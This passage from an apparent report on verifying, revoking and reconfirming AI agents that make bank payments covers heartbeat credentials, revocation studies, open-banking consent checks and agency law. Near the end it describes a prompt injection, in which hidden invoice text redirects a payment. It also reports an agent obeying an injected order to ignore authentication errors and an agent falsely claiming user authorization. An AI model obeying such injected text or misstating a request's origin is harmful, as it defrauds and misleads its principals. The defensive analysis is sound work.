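If a bank regularly asks customers to verify their agents, thieves can imitate the request, as they did with false proof-of-life texts to Brazilian pensioners. Keys that work at only one site defend well against the simplest version of this fraud. If a false notice sends the joiner's agent to a copy of the bank's website, the authenticator has no key for that address and signs nothing. Her own passkey protects her in the same way.

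A thief who uses the real website is harder to defend against. The thief starts a genuine registration for another agent and persuades the joiner that the approval request on her phone is a routine check, so the signature she gives is genuine. The bank's best protection is to tell her on the approval screen that she is authorizing a new agent and ask whether she started the registration. Ganesan acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people read such prompts carefully.

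If the thief succeeds, the thief's agent will pass every later check that relies on the enrolment. It can have a secure chip, approved software and a perfect record of answering challenges, just as an impostor enrolled under a dead woman's name would pass every fingerprint scan. Ganesan's registration depends on the joiner's passkey, which is only as trustworthy as the bank's procedure for attaching it to her account. If the bank lets anyone who can read her email add a new passkey, the agent's security depends on her email password. A later check can catch a bad enrolment only if it uses something the enrolment did not supply, such as a phone number the bank already had or a visit to a branch.

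Web Bot Auth has almost no enrolment to corrupt, but this also means that anyone can register a web address resembling a well-known company's, publish keys there and produce valid signatures. Meunier and Major say that a signature does not show that its owner is the well-known company. They also warn that if a site stores keys without recording which address each came from, an attacker's request can pass as another company's, and that company has no way of noticing. Because the visitor chooses the address from which the site fetches keys, the site also needs to limit where it looks and how much it downloads.

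A corrupt or compromised issuer is worse still, because everything it signs looks genuine. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a weakness in OAuth's token exchange, the procedure for swapping one token for another when work passes between agents. A compromised intermediary can present a user's token and an agent's token from two unrelated jobs and get back a properly signed token that records a delegation that never happened.

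Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every step, so that a relying party can check the whole chain. The proposal is one person's draft, not an agreed standard. The receipts come from the same server that stores the users' credentials, so a corrupt server could presumably issue false ones. Sweeney notes that the scheme could work alongside another draft, in which users sign receipts themselves and record them in a permanent log before the agent acts. Those receipts remove the need to trust the operator, but users have another thing to sign.

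The action records in Ganesan's design are a partial answer. Each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, every bank receives the latest fingerprint at sign-in, and the authenticator regularly deposits it in a public log. Anyone who later deletes or rewrites a record leaves a visible break in the chain, but the chain cannot expose a record that was false when the authenticator wrote it. The design also does not address a compromised identity provider (the service that vouches for an organisation's users) or a person who knowingly approves harmful actions. A company would need a second approver to guard against a dishonest finance director.

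On the open web, a few companies do much of the checking. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic to 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues tested and account for 75% of the refusals. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says an agent qualifies as a "signed agent" only if it follows Cloudflare's policy and Cloudflare can validate its signatures. This saves the timber merchant from checking signatures, but a mistake or break-in at one of these companies could admit impostors, or shut out legitimate agents, at thousands of sites at once.

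## Ending an agent's authority on time

In June 2025 Context.ai released an online workspace in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted the workspace "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings appear to have let an employee give an outside service broad access to the company's Google accounts.

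In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems. According to its *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, the company hired a forensics firm, warned one customer and shut down the whole environment. About a month later, after hearing from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted settings in which Vercel's customers had stored keys, tokens and database passwords (Vercel, 2026). Vercel warned those customers that deleting their accounts would not end the risk, because the stolen secrets might still give access to other systems. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

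Shutting down Context.ai's servers would not by itself cancel a token that Google accepted. Context.ai had already closed the product by April, but Vercel was still urging Google administrators that month to check whether anyone in their organisations used the app. Neither company says when the attacker used the stolen token, so it is unclear whether cancelling every token in March would have prevented the break-in at Vercel.

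The three ways to end an agent's authority are revocation, short expiry and heartbeats. To revoke it, somebody has to cancel the credential and every relying party has to find out. With short expiry, the authority lapses unless the agent renews it. A heartbeat is a short signed message that a controlling program sends at fixed intervals, and the agent's authority ends soon after the messages stop. If everyone forgets about an agent, a credential that depends on revocation keeps working. Expiry and heartbeats end a forgotten agent's authority without anyone having to act, but only if whatever renews the credential or sends the heartbeats stops. Both also cut off honest agents when a renewal or message fails.

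### How rarely anyone revokes

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and passwords, reports that 64% of the working secrets it found in 2022 still worked in January 2026 (The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break*, 2026). A likely reason, as the article's title suggests, is that several legitimate programs may share a key, and the owner may not know which ones would fail without it. But delaying revocation is also risky. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used an unrevoked key for LiteLLM, software that connects programs to AI models, to steal tokens and publish a malicious software release.

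Website certificates provide a much larger measurement. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the site named in the address bar. The issuer checks who controls the domain name when it issues the certificate, but the owner may give up the name before the certificate expires. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) tracked 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. It studied 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domain's registration and found that issuers had revoked only 4.3% of them.

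The median certificate in this group stayed valid for 75 days after its domain lapsed, out of a usual lifetime of 90 days. Revoking a certificate typically removed 92% of the remaining time. But the revocation rate was only 11.6% even when someone new had registered the domain and the old holder could impersonate them.

The sample is not typical of honest owners. About 40% of the certificates belonged to domains that disappeared within five days of registration, which suggests that bulk buyers were discarding names or registrars were removing abusive ones. Such buyers have little reason to revoke anything, so a bank's customers may well be better at revoking.

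Shorter lifetimes work even if the owner does nothing. Let's Encrypt, whose 90-day certificates dominate the sample, plans to make 45 days its default by 2027, and an industry rule will cap certificates at 47 days by 2029. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues expect these changes to cut the median excess roughly in half. For example, if a domain lapses 15 days after its certificate is issued, a 90-day certificate has 75 days left, while a 45-day one has 30. However, honest owners must renew twice as often, and the study does not count sites that failed because a renewal went wrong.

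The same researchers examined two systems that check ownership only once. Maven Central, a library of Java software, lets whoever proves control of a domain publish under its name. About 15% of those publishing rights had outlived the domain registration behind them. The Ethereum Name Service, which links domain names to cryptocurrency wallets, had the same problem with 24% of the links made by its older method, and nobody had ever cleared one. A newer method looks up the domain's record each time someone uses the link, so a link can be stale only for the few minutes that computers may remember an earlier answer. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 of these newer links have stopped working because they lost their supporting record, whereas under the older method they would all still be valid.

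### When a revocation arrives but nothing stops

A revocation can reach the right organisation and still have no effect. Large systems often place gateways between agents and tools, and each gateway keeps a local copy of the permissions it enforces. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with two receivers for revocation notices, each serving four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

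Both receivers acknowledged the notice and stored it, so the delivery looked completely successful to the sender. Yet 112 of the next 225 calls went through and took effect. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separate installations, and no calls got through when delivery worked normally. The researchers had assigned those 112 calls to the disconnected gateways in advance, so the proportion does not measure how often real revocations fail.

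They repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own actions. With the fault, the gateways allowed 344 calls after the revocation, and 145 of them took effect. With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and an independent check of the files and databases finds no later effects within a set period. By that standard, the joiner's bank should not tell her that it has cancelled her agent until the payment servers have confirmed the cancellation. A short expiry date on each gateway's copy of the permission would also limit the damage if a revocation notice never arrived.

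### How a heartbeat credential works

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a test that a relying party can run without contacting anyone. It addresses a problem that arises when one agent starts others. In the paper's example, a coding agent starts 50 helpers to repair a large program and then begins producing unsafe code. The operator shuts the coding agent down, but the helpers keep changing the program because each has a token that is valid for an hour.

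The scheme calls the controlling agent the parent and each helper a child, and it has four steps:

1. **Setup.** The parent creates a signing key for each child and issues a credential containing a fingerprint of the child's name and the parent's public heartbeat key. The relying party stores that public key.
2. **Heartbeat.** The scheme divides time into intervals of Δ seconds and numbers them, so the interval number at time *t* is *t*/Δ rounded down. In each interval, the parent signs a message containing the number and sends it to its children.
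3. **Proof.** When a child wants to act, the relying party sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with the latest interval number and the parent's signature, then returns everything with its credential.
4. **Test.** The relying party calculates the current interval number from its own clock. It accepts the child only if the heartbeat is recent enough, the parent's signature is valid, the fingerprint matches this parent and child, and the child's signature is valid.

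Let *W* be the maximum age of a heartbeat. Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds and tests *W* = 30 seconds, so a heartbeat may be up to three intervals old.

Suppose the parent stops at time *s*, during interval *n*. Interval *n* began at *n*Δ, which is no later than *s*. The relying party accepts the last heartbeat through interval *n* + *W*/Δ, so it stops accepting when its clock reads (*n* + 1)Δ + *W*. That reading is no later than *s* + *W* + Δ. If the clock may be slow by up to ε seconds, the true time can be later by the same amount. The exposure window is therefore at most

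*W* + Δ + ε = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

For example, if the parent stops at 1,203 seconds, its last heartbeat is number 120. A relying party with an accurate clock accepts that heartbeat until 1,240 seconds, which is 37 seconds after the shutdown. This delay is longest when the parent stops just after an interval begins, and about ten seconds shorter when it stops just before one ends.

If the relying party's clock is slow, heartbeats look newer than they are and the exposure lasts longer. In Deochake's test, it reached 70 seconds with a clock 30 seconds slow. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older, so the relying party may refuse honest agents.

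The published algorithm rejects old interval numbers but does not test for future ones, although Deochake's software rejected them in testing. Implementers should add that test because a parent can tell its children to shut down by broadcasting a special heartbeat with the largest possible interval number. Without the test, a child that ignores the order might be able to present that message as a heartbeat that never expires. The test must also tolerate small clock errors, or a relying party whose clock is slightly slow will reject new heartbeats at the start of each interval.

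### Tool calls after the shutdown

Deochake tested the scheme with five workers that used GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, to operate software tools. After the controlling agent stopped, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more calls during 44.7 seconds of observation. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference between 175 and 48 depends on how long Deochake watched. Over the full hour, ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls at that rate. The heartbeat test also used stricter settings than those above, with a 20-second limit. At the same rate, a 41-second limit would allow up to about 160 calls, which could be a serious problem if each call were a payment.

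In a further test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and carry on. The worker obeyed, but all ten of its attempts failed once its heartbeat had expired. When the only defence was software that filtered the agent's behaviour, the same instruction led to 20 successful calls after the shutdown. The relying party enforces the heartbeat test, so persuading the agent to ignore it has no effect. The checks added 0.7% to the agents' time on five typical tasks.

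Deochake's main result is a 90-fold reduction in exposure, from 3,600 seconds with a one-hour token to 40 seconds. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the reduction is only 7.5-fold. A relying party that checks every request with the issuer would normally learn of a revocation almost at once, so a heartbeat helps it mainly when it cannot reach the issuer.

The table compares credentials that a relying party checks without asking the issuer. It ignores clock error for the certificate and the token.

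| Credential | Renewals or heartbeats a day | Longest exposure after shutdown | Longest interruption an honest agent can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 24 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Five-minute certificate | 288 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Ten-second heartbeat, 30-second maximum age | 8,640 | 41 seconds | About 40 seconds |

The last two columns are nearly the same because a relying party cannot tell a parent that has stopped from one whose messages are not getting through. A later section covers how to choose the interval.

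Adopting the scheme only partly is also risky. Deochake suggests giving the underlying OAuth token a lifetime of about 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to end the authority much sooner. A relying party that does not check the heartbeat would then accept a dead parent's helper for up to a day, instead of the hour at most that the ordinary token allows.

### How many honest agents it turns away

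Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals and randomly discarded some of the heartbeats. With 10% of messages lost, the relying party wrongly rejected 0.15% of attempts. Deochake says this rate is low because a child must miss four heartbeats in a row before it fails. But if losses are independent, the chance of losing four in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, which is a fifteenth of the simulated rate.

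Most of the difference probably comes from the beginning of the simulation, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. If each message has a probability *p* of being lost, the average rejection rate over 100 intervals would be

(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + 97*p*⁴) / 100.

This gives 0.12% when *p* is 10%, 0.40% when it is 20% and 1.20% when it is 30%. The last two are very close to the simulated rates of 0.39% and 1.24%. If this explanation is right, new agents face a much higher risk than the average. A helper that exists for only one interval would fail 10% of the time. The parent could avoid this by giving each child a current heartbeat at creation.

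Even a 0.01% rate of wrongful rejection adds up when checks are frequent. An agent that proves its identity every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day, so at 10% message loss it would have nearly one wrongful rejection a day. At 1% loss, under the same assumptions, it would have about one every 30 years.

These calculations assume that each loss is independent, but network failures usually affect many messages in a row. An interruption of 40 seconds would stop every child at once, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. The route that messages take also matters. In another simulation, where each agent forwarded heartbeats to three others, the relying party wrongly rejected 10.8% of attempts, mainly because about 11% of the agents were disconnected from the rest. When each agent forwarded to five others, there were no wrongful rejections.

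Sending each heartbeat by two independent routes reduces these rejections without lengthening the exposure. Giving children heartbeats for future intervals also reduces them, but three extra heartbeats would let a child continue for another 30 seconds after its parent stopped. Deochake argues that this does not weaken safety because the operator can replace the heartbeat key. However, relying parties would have to be online to learn of the new key, which the scheme is partly meant to avoid.

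### Stolen keys and undetected misconduct

A thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can keep producing valid heartbeats after the real parent has stopped. The operator must then tell every relying party to reject the key, which is ordinary revocation with its usual delays. Deochake acknowledges this and recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. Because the scheme calculates the heartbeat key from the parent's main private key, the main key needs the same protection. Malware on the parent's computer may still be able to use the secure hardware to sign another heartbeat.

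Stopping one child is harder than stopping all of them. Deochake's method withholds new heartbeats from that child while its siblings continue to receive them. But the parent sends every child the same heartbeat, so a hijacked child could continue if it obtained a copy from a sibling or the network. A separate heartbeat for each child would close this gap, although the parent would have to sign many more messages.

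The published test covers one parent and one child, but a helper may also have a grandparent and more distant ancestors. The relying party has to verify a signature for each level. Otherwise, an intermediate agent could ignore the shutdown and keep its own helpers running. When Deochake stopped the top agent in a group of 49 arranged over four levels, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit.

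The scheme does not detect misconduct, so the 41 seconds begin only when somebody stops the parent. If a thief uses a forged invoice to hijack the joiner's agent on Monday and the joiner does not notice until Thursday, the thief controls the agent for three days before the 41 seconds begin. A heartbeat is also no evidence that the joiner is still alive, because it is sent automatically.

### Jobs that a service has already accepted

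Suppose the joiner's agent schedules a payment on Wednesday for Friday, and she cancels the agent on Thursday. The bank might refuse every new request from the agent but still make Friday's payment, because it accepted the instruction while the agent's credential was valid. Shorter-lived tokens or more frequent heartbeats would not stop the payment unless the bank checked the mandate again on Friday.

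*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines how to establish that an authority can have no further effects. Zhu and Wang point out that two widely used standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and Agent2Agent for passing tasks between agents, treat cancellation as a request, which a service can acknowledge while the work continues. The table adapts their comparison of signs that an operator might mistake for a complete stop.

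| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepts a cancellation | The service has received the request or tried to act on it | The job, any jobs it started, and messages it has already passed on |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and other credentials |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, saved permissions and accepted work |

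Their solution begins with a central record that retires the old authority and blocks new permissions under it. Each service then installs a barrier at the point where an action takes effect, such as when the bank sends the money. After that, the service refuses anything that depends on the retired authority, and it reports which actions it accepted before the barrier and which jobs it passed to other services.

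A coordinator compares these reports and matches every job that left one service with a record of its arrival at another. Without this comparison, two services could each correctly report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them. The coordinator declares the authority finished only when all the records agree. Otherwise, including when a service does not respond, it reports that work is still running or that the status is unknown.

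Zhu and Wang ran a few scripted tests in which a job scheduled before the shutdown tried to take effect afterwards. The job succeeded in two runs that used cancellation alone and in one that retired the authority centrally but installed no barrier. It failed in two runs with both measures, and in two more that tested a restart and an outdated program. The tests used no real outside services, so they show that the logic works but not how many companies would install the barriers. If a service cannot report its state, the result will stay uncertain indefinitely.

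The barrier cannot undo a payment that has already gone out. It also does not determine what should happen to half-finished work, which is part of designing how the system responds to a failed check.

### Helpers with a second source of authority

Stopping every helper below a cancelled agent can shut out legitimate ones. Imagine that the joiner has one agent for invoices, A, and another for her tax return, B. Both use a bookkeeping helper, C, which in turn uses a document reader, D:

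- The joiner authorizes A and B.
- A authorizes C.
- B also authorizes C.
- C authorizes D.

If the joiner withdraws A's permission to use C, a system that cuts off everything below that point will stop C and D, even though B still needs them and its own permission is still valid. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that a revocation name the particular link between two agents and stop only agents with no other valid route back to the principal.

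Let *R* be the set of agents that the joiner's authority reaches before the change, and *R′* the set it reaches afterwards. The system should stop the agents in *R* that are not in *R′*. Removing the link from A to C leaves both sets equal to {A, B, C, D}, so no agents stop. If there were no link from B to C, the same removal would make *R′* equal to {A, B}, and C and D would stop.

Withdrawals that happen together need a single calculation. Removing only A's link to C stops no agents, and neither does removing only B's. A system that calculates the two effects separately and combines them will therefore leave C and D running, even though removing both links has cut them off. In tests on random networks, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

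Liu and colleagues also ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid source of authority. Limiting the cut to one organisation's agents left at least one agent wrongly active in all 880 cases where authority should also have ended in another organisation. Liu and colleagues' rule made neither error. These totals include many repetitions of the same designs, so they show what each rule does but not how often the situation arises in practice. Sharing seems common, since 31 of 47 workflow diagrams from published LangGraph applications contained a component with more than one parent. However, those diagrams show the flow of work, which may differ from the flow of permission.

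The rule assumes that either source of authority is enough by itself. If a company requires both its finance director and its accountant to approve a helper, the helper should stop when either one withdraws approval. The relying party must also have received the latest revocations, which VERA leaves to another system to deliver.

Keeping C active creates another problem if it still has work from A. C may continue B's tax return, but it should not use B's permission to finish a payment that A requested. Zhu and Wang therefore require each job to record the authority it depends on. When A's authority ends, a job that relied on it can continue only if its record moves, in a single step, to another authority that independently covers that job. In this example, B's permission would have to cover the payment itself, not just the use of C.

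## Confirming that the principal still consents and is still in control

A bank can cancel an agent's credential in seconds, but only after it learns that the agent's authority should end. If the joiner no longer wants her agent but has told nobody, no register or revocation list will show this, so the bank has to ask her. European regulators have already tried asking bank customers this kind of question at fixed intervals.

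### The 90-day check in open banking

Open banking lets customers connect a bank account to another company's service, such as an app that shows balances from several banks. EU law requires strong customer authentication whenever someone views an account online, even through such an app. The customer must give two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical rules, feared that requiring this at every access would put the apps out of business. EBA's *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) explains that the authority therefore let banks skip the check for balances and recent transactions if the customer passed it at the first access and at least every 90 days afterwards.

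Banks did not have to use this exemption. Some asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and others at every access. Asking at every access ruled out services such as online bookkeeping, which fetch data when the customer isn't there to enter a code. Customers with several banks had to authenticate separately with each, often on different dates.

The drop-out figures come from companies that wanted the rule changed. The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*, written by the head of the trade association FDATA Europe, reports that the association's members lost between 13% and 65% of customers, depending on the type of business. *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry* (Duncan, 2021) reports that the industry also complained of wasted time and high drop-out rates when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted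 it.

At one provider, 327 of every 1,000 customers did not re-authenticate after day 90, yet more than half of them later logged in to the service. Of the 673 who did re-authenticate, only 40% (about 270) did so at day 90, and the rest came back later. The check therefore interrupted the service for almost three-quarters of customers and cut off at least 160 who apparently still wanted it, a wrongful rejection rate of at least 16% in one cycle. These figures come from a single unnamed company whose trade association was lobbying against the rule, so other services may have done better.

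The UK and the EU changed the rule in different ways.

| | Original rule | UK from March 2022 | EU from July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks the customer | The bank | The company that runs the app | The bank |
| Longest interval | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| What the customer does | Gives two proofs of identity | Answers yes or no | Gives two proofs of identity |
| Can the bank ask more often? | Yes | Yes, but the FCA discourages it | Only with documented grounds to suspect fraud |

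In *PS21/19* (2021), the FCA strongly encouraged banks to stop re-authenticating customers and told app companies to reconfirm consent instead. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes the new check as a simple "yes" or "no". The EBA received 1,278 responses to its own proposal. Some respondents wanted to keep the 90-day interval because they feared fraud, while others wanted a year or no renewal at all. The EBA could not abolish renewal because the directive itself requires authentication.

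Neither error rate was well known when the UK acted. The FCA did not estimate the benefits because it knew of no data for predicting how many more customers the apps would keep (*Regulator Assessment*, 2021). Only three of 90 responses opposed the change. More than 16 million people later used open banking in a single year (Radmore, *FCA notes open banking progress*), but use grew for several reasons, including a new kind of recurring payment.

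The two reforms also collect different evidence. Under the original rule and the EU's revision, customers prove their identity to the bank, which infers that they still consent. The UK version has customers confirm their consent to the app's provider, which infers their identity from their use of the app. This means the request for consent no longer comes from the bank, which may compete with the app, but from a company that loses a customer whenever someone declines. The maker of the joiner's agent would also have an interest in her consenting, so her bank should ask her itself. The bank should also be wary of copying the relaxed intervals, because these apps could only read an account, while her agent can spend from it.

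Regulators are moving further away from compulsory renewal. The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) says the authentication standards have helped reduce fraud but cause burdensome friction. The government plans to revoke them so that the FCA can write outcomes-based rules. In the EU, member states' governments adopted a new payments regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). According to Finologee, a vendor that has analysed the agreed text, banks will have to give customers a dashboard listing each company with access, the purpose, and the dates it used the data. Customers will be able to withdraw a consent there and restore it within 48 hours. The main rules apply 21 months after the regulation takes effect, so the dashboards will probably not be compulsory before 2028.

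A dashboard wrongly rejects nobody, but it catches an unwanted agent only if the principal looks at it.

### Approving without reading

People who do answer may not have considered the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate may be reasonable. To measure how often people approve commands they shouldn't, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

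The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the joiner would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated reviewer. But other work supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports were in both groups.

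A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a principal is satisfied. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work instead of growing trust.

Many companies face a slower version of the same problem, because they require managers to review periodically which systems each employee can use and to approve or remove each permission. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed reviewers and found that they struggled with the number of permissions, the technical detail and the frequency of the reviews. The researchers then designed a display that showed each person's access and its history more clearly, and compared it with two commercial designs. Their display made reviewers faster in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and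 less accurate in another. A manager who had to review forty agents as well as forty employees would have even less time for each permission.

Bayes' rule shows how little a habitual yes is worth. When a principal answers yes, the odds that the mandate is unwanted change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(yes | unwanted) / P(yes | wanted).

As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of mandates are unwanted, that principals with unwanted mandates say yes as often as the testers approved the dangerous command (86.4%), and that other principals say yes 97% of the time. About 0.9% of the confirmed mandates would still be unwanted, barely below the original 1%. If a better question led half of the principals with unwanted mandates to say no, that share would fall to about 0.5%, so the bank gains more from improving the question than from collecting more yes answers.

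### Questions that can get a no

Asking users to approve a plan may be a better check than asking them to approve each action. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more that needs changing, but they also describe something the user has an opinion about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a single raw command, and that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users to guess.

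Asking "Do you still authorize this agent?" would have the same fault. The joiner's bank could instead show her what the agent has done since the last confirmation: 14 payments to six suppliers, €9,300 in total, including one supplier it had never paid before and one whose account number had changed. The bank should take this summary from its own payment records, because a hijacked agent could leave payments out. The bank should also show totals, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Four payments of €1,900 look ordinary separately, but not if all four went to the same new supplier on one day.

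The easiest answer should also be a safe one. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that offers users several permissions, some broader than others. Participants chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompt. The sample was small, but the idea would be easy to apply to renewals. If the agent has paid six suppliers and never more than €900 at once, the bank could offer to renew its permission for those suppliers with a limit of €1,000, and the joiner would have to select anything broader. This would also block some legitimate payments, such as an annual insurance premium, so the bank should base its offer on at least twelve months of payments.

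Finally, "yes" should not always be the right answer. The bank could list five firms, including two the agent has never paid, and ask the person answering which ones the agent should keep paying. Someone who ticks every box has probably not read the list. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images so that screeners regularly have something to find. But an honest customer who doesn't recognise a merchant's registered name would also get the question wrong, so a bank would have to test the wording on real customers before letting a wrong answer stop any payments.

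The wording of a prompt can also push people towards saying yes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that described the action without recommending approval. A bank should do the same and avoid wording such as "Tap to keep your agent working".

### Principals who cannot answer

Asking the principal better questions does not help if she is dead. The joiner's passkey would protect against an agent that answers for her, but a relative who knows her phone's code may be able to confirm as her, much as relatives withdrew dead pensioners' money with their bank cards. A death register is better evidence of whether she is alive, although Brazil's auditors found gaps in their country's register.

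Loss of mental capacity is harder to detect because it can be gradual and public registers usually don't record it. After a stroke, the joiner might still unlock her phone and tap "yes" without understanding the question. She can prepare by appointing someone under a power of attorney that remains valid after she loses capacity, such as a lasting power of attorney in England. Once that person has registered with the bank, the bank should send them the confirmations.

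If the joiner had incorporated her firm, the bank could check the company register to see whether it still exists. In England, a dissolved company's property normally passes to the Crown, so an agent that kept paying the firm's invoices would be spending the Crown's money. But the registrar can dissolve a company merely because it appears to be inactive, and if a court or the registrar later restores it, the law treats it as though it had never been dissolved. The bank should therefore keep the old mandate on file in case the firm is restored.

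When a finance director leaves a company, the company is still the principal of any agent the director set up. It may still want the agent, but there may be nobody left who knows what the agent is for. If the agent uses the director's own login, closing that account stops the agent, perhaps on the day before it was due to pay salaries. If the agent has its own credential, it keeps running unsupervised. A company can avoid both outcomes by recording a responsible role and a deputy for each agent, and by having the personnel system prompt the deputy to take over or cancel the agent when the person in that role leaves.

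### Agency law after a death

Agency law governs people who act for others. Under the traditional English rule, the principal's death ends the agent's authority immediately, even if nobody knows about it. Mental incapacity can have the same effect. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become of unsound mind. The Court of Appeal made them pay the other side's costs because they had implied an authority they no longer had.

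Legislators and courts have softened this rule. In England and Wales, the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 protects an agent with a formal power of attorney, and anyone who deals with that agent, if they do not know that the principal has died. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, holds that the principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. A third party may also be able to rely on the appearance of authority for as long as that is reasonable. Germany's civil code instead presumes that, in case of doubt, a mandate survives the principal's death.

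The older law on cheques is closer to the joiner's case. A British bank's authority to pay a customer's cheque ends when the bank receives notice of the customer's death. For ten days after the death, an American bank that knows of it may still pay cheques the customer had already written, unless someone claiming an interest in the account objects. The case for honouring an AI agent's payments is weaker, because the agent may choose the supplier, the amount and the date after its principal's death, whereas a cheque records a decision the customer made while alive.

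These rules are hard to apply to software. Under the *Restatement*, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. A rule that depends on what the agent knows therefore cannot apply unless the company that runs the program has agreed to act for the joiner. American legislation on electronic transactions allows programs to form binding contracts even when no person reviews them, but that does not settle what happens when the person using the program dies. In its consultation, the Treasury asks whether the UK's rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by AI agents.

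Until legislators answer such questions, the joiner's mandate should at least state that the agent must stop when the bank learns of her death, and name someone the bank can contact. The law gives the bank little reason to check whether she has died, because several of these rules protect a bank that doesn't know. Brazil's former rule did give banks a reason to check, because it made them refund pensions after recording a false proof of life.

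### How a forged invoice redirects a genuine agent

The joiner may be alive, capable and happy with her agent while somebody else directs it. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text. Developers mark which parts come from the user and train the model to give them priority, but nothing forces the model to ignore a command in the rest. An attack on the joiner's agent might go as follows:

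1. She tells the agent to pay the invoices due this week.
2. The agent opens an invoice in which someone has hidden a line of white text, giving a "corrected" account number for the timber merchant.
3. The model processes the line together with her instruction and writes a payment request that uses the new number.
4. The agent's software attaches the genuine token and signs the request with the genuine key.
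5. The bank confirms the signature, the expiry date and the €2,000 limit, then sends the money to the thief.

The thief has not stolen or altered anything the bank checks. The agent's heartbeats would also continue, because they come from a program that does not read invoices.

Asking the agent whether it is still working for the joiner would achieve very little, because the same model would produce the answer and might still be working from text that includes the forged line. It could answer "yes" because the thief had included instructions for that question, or because nothing in the text identified the new account number as a stranger's. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a related weakness. An agent claimed that a user had asked it to store something in its memory, and the permission policy accepted the claim without asking anyone. The attack succeeded under every approval design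 in the study, which concludes that an agent's account of where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

A person who relies on what the agent tells them is also poorly placed to tell whether someone has compromised it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research which found that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

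### Confirmation that bypasses the agent

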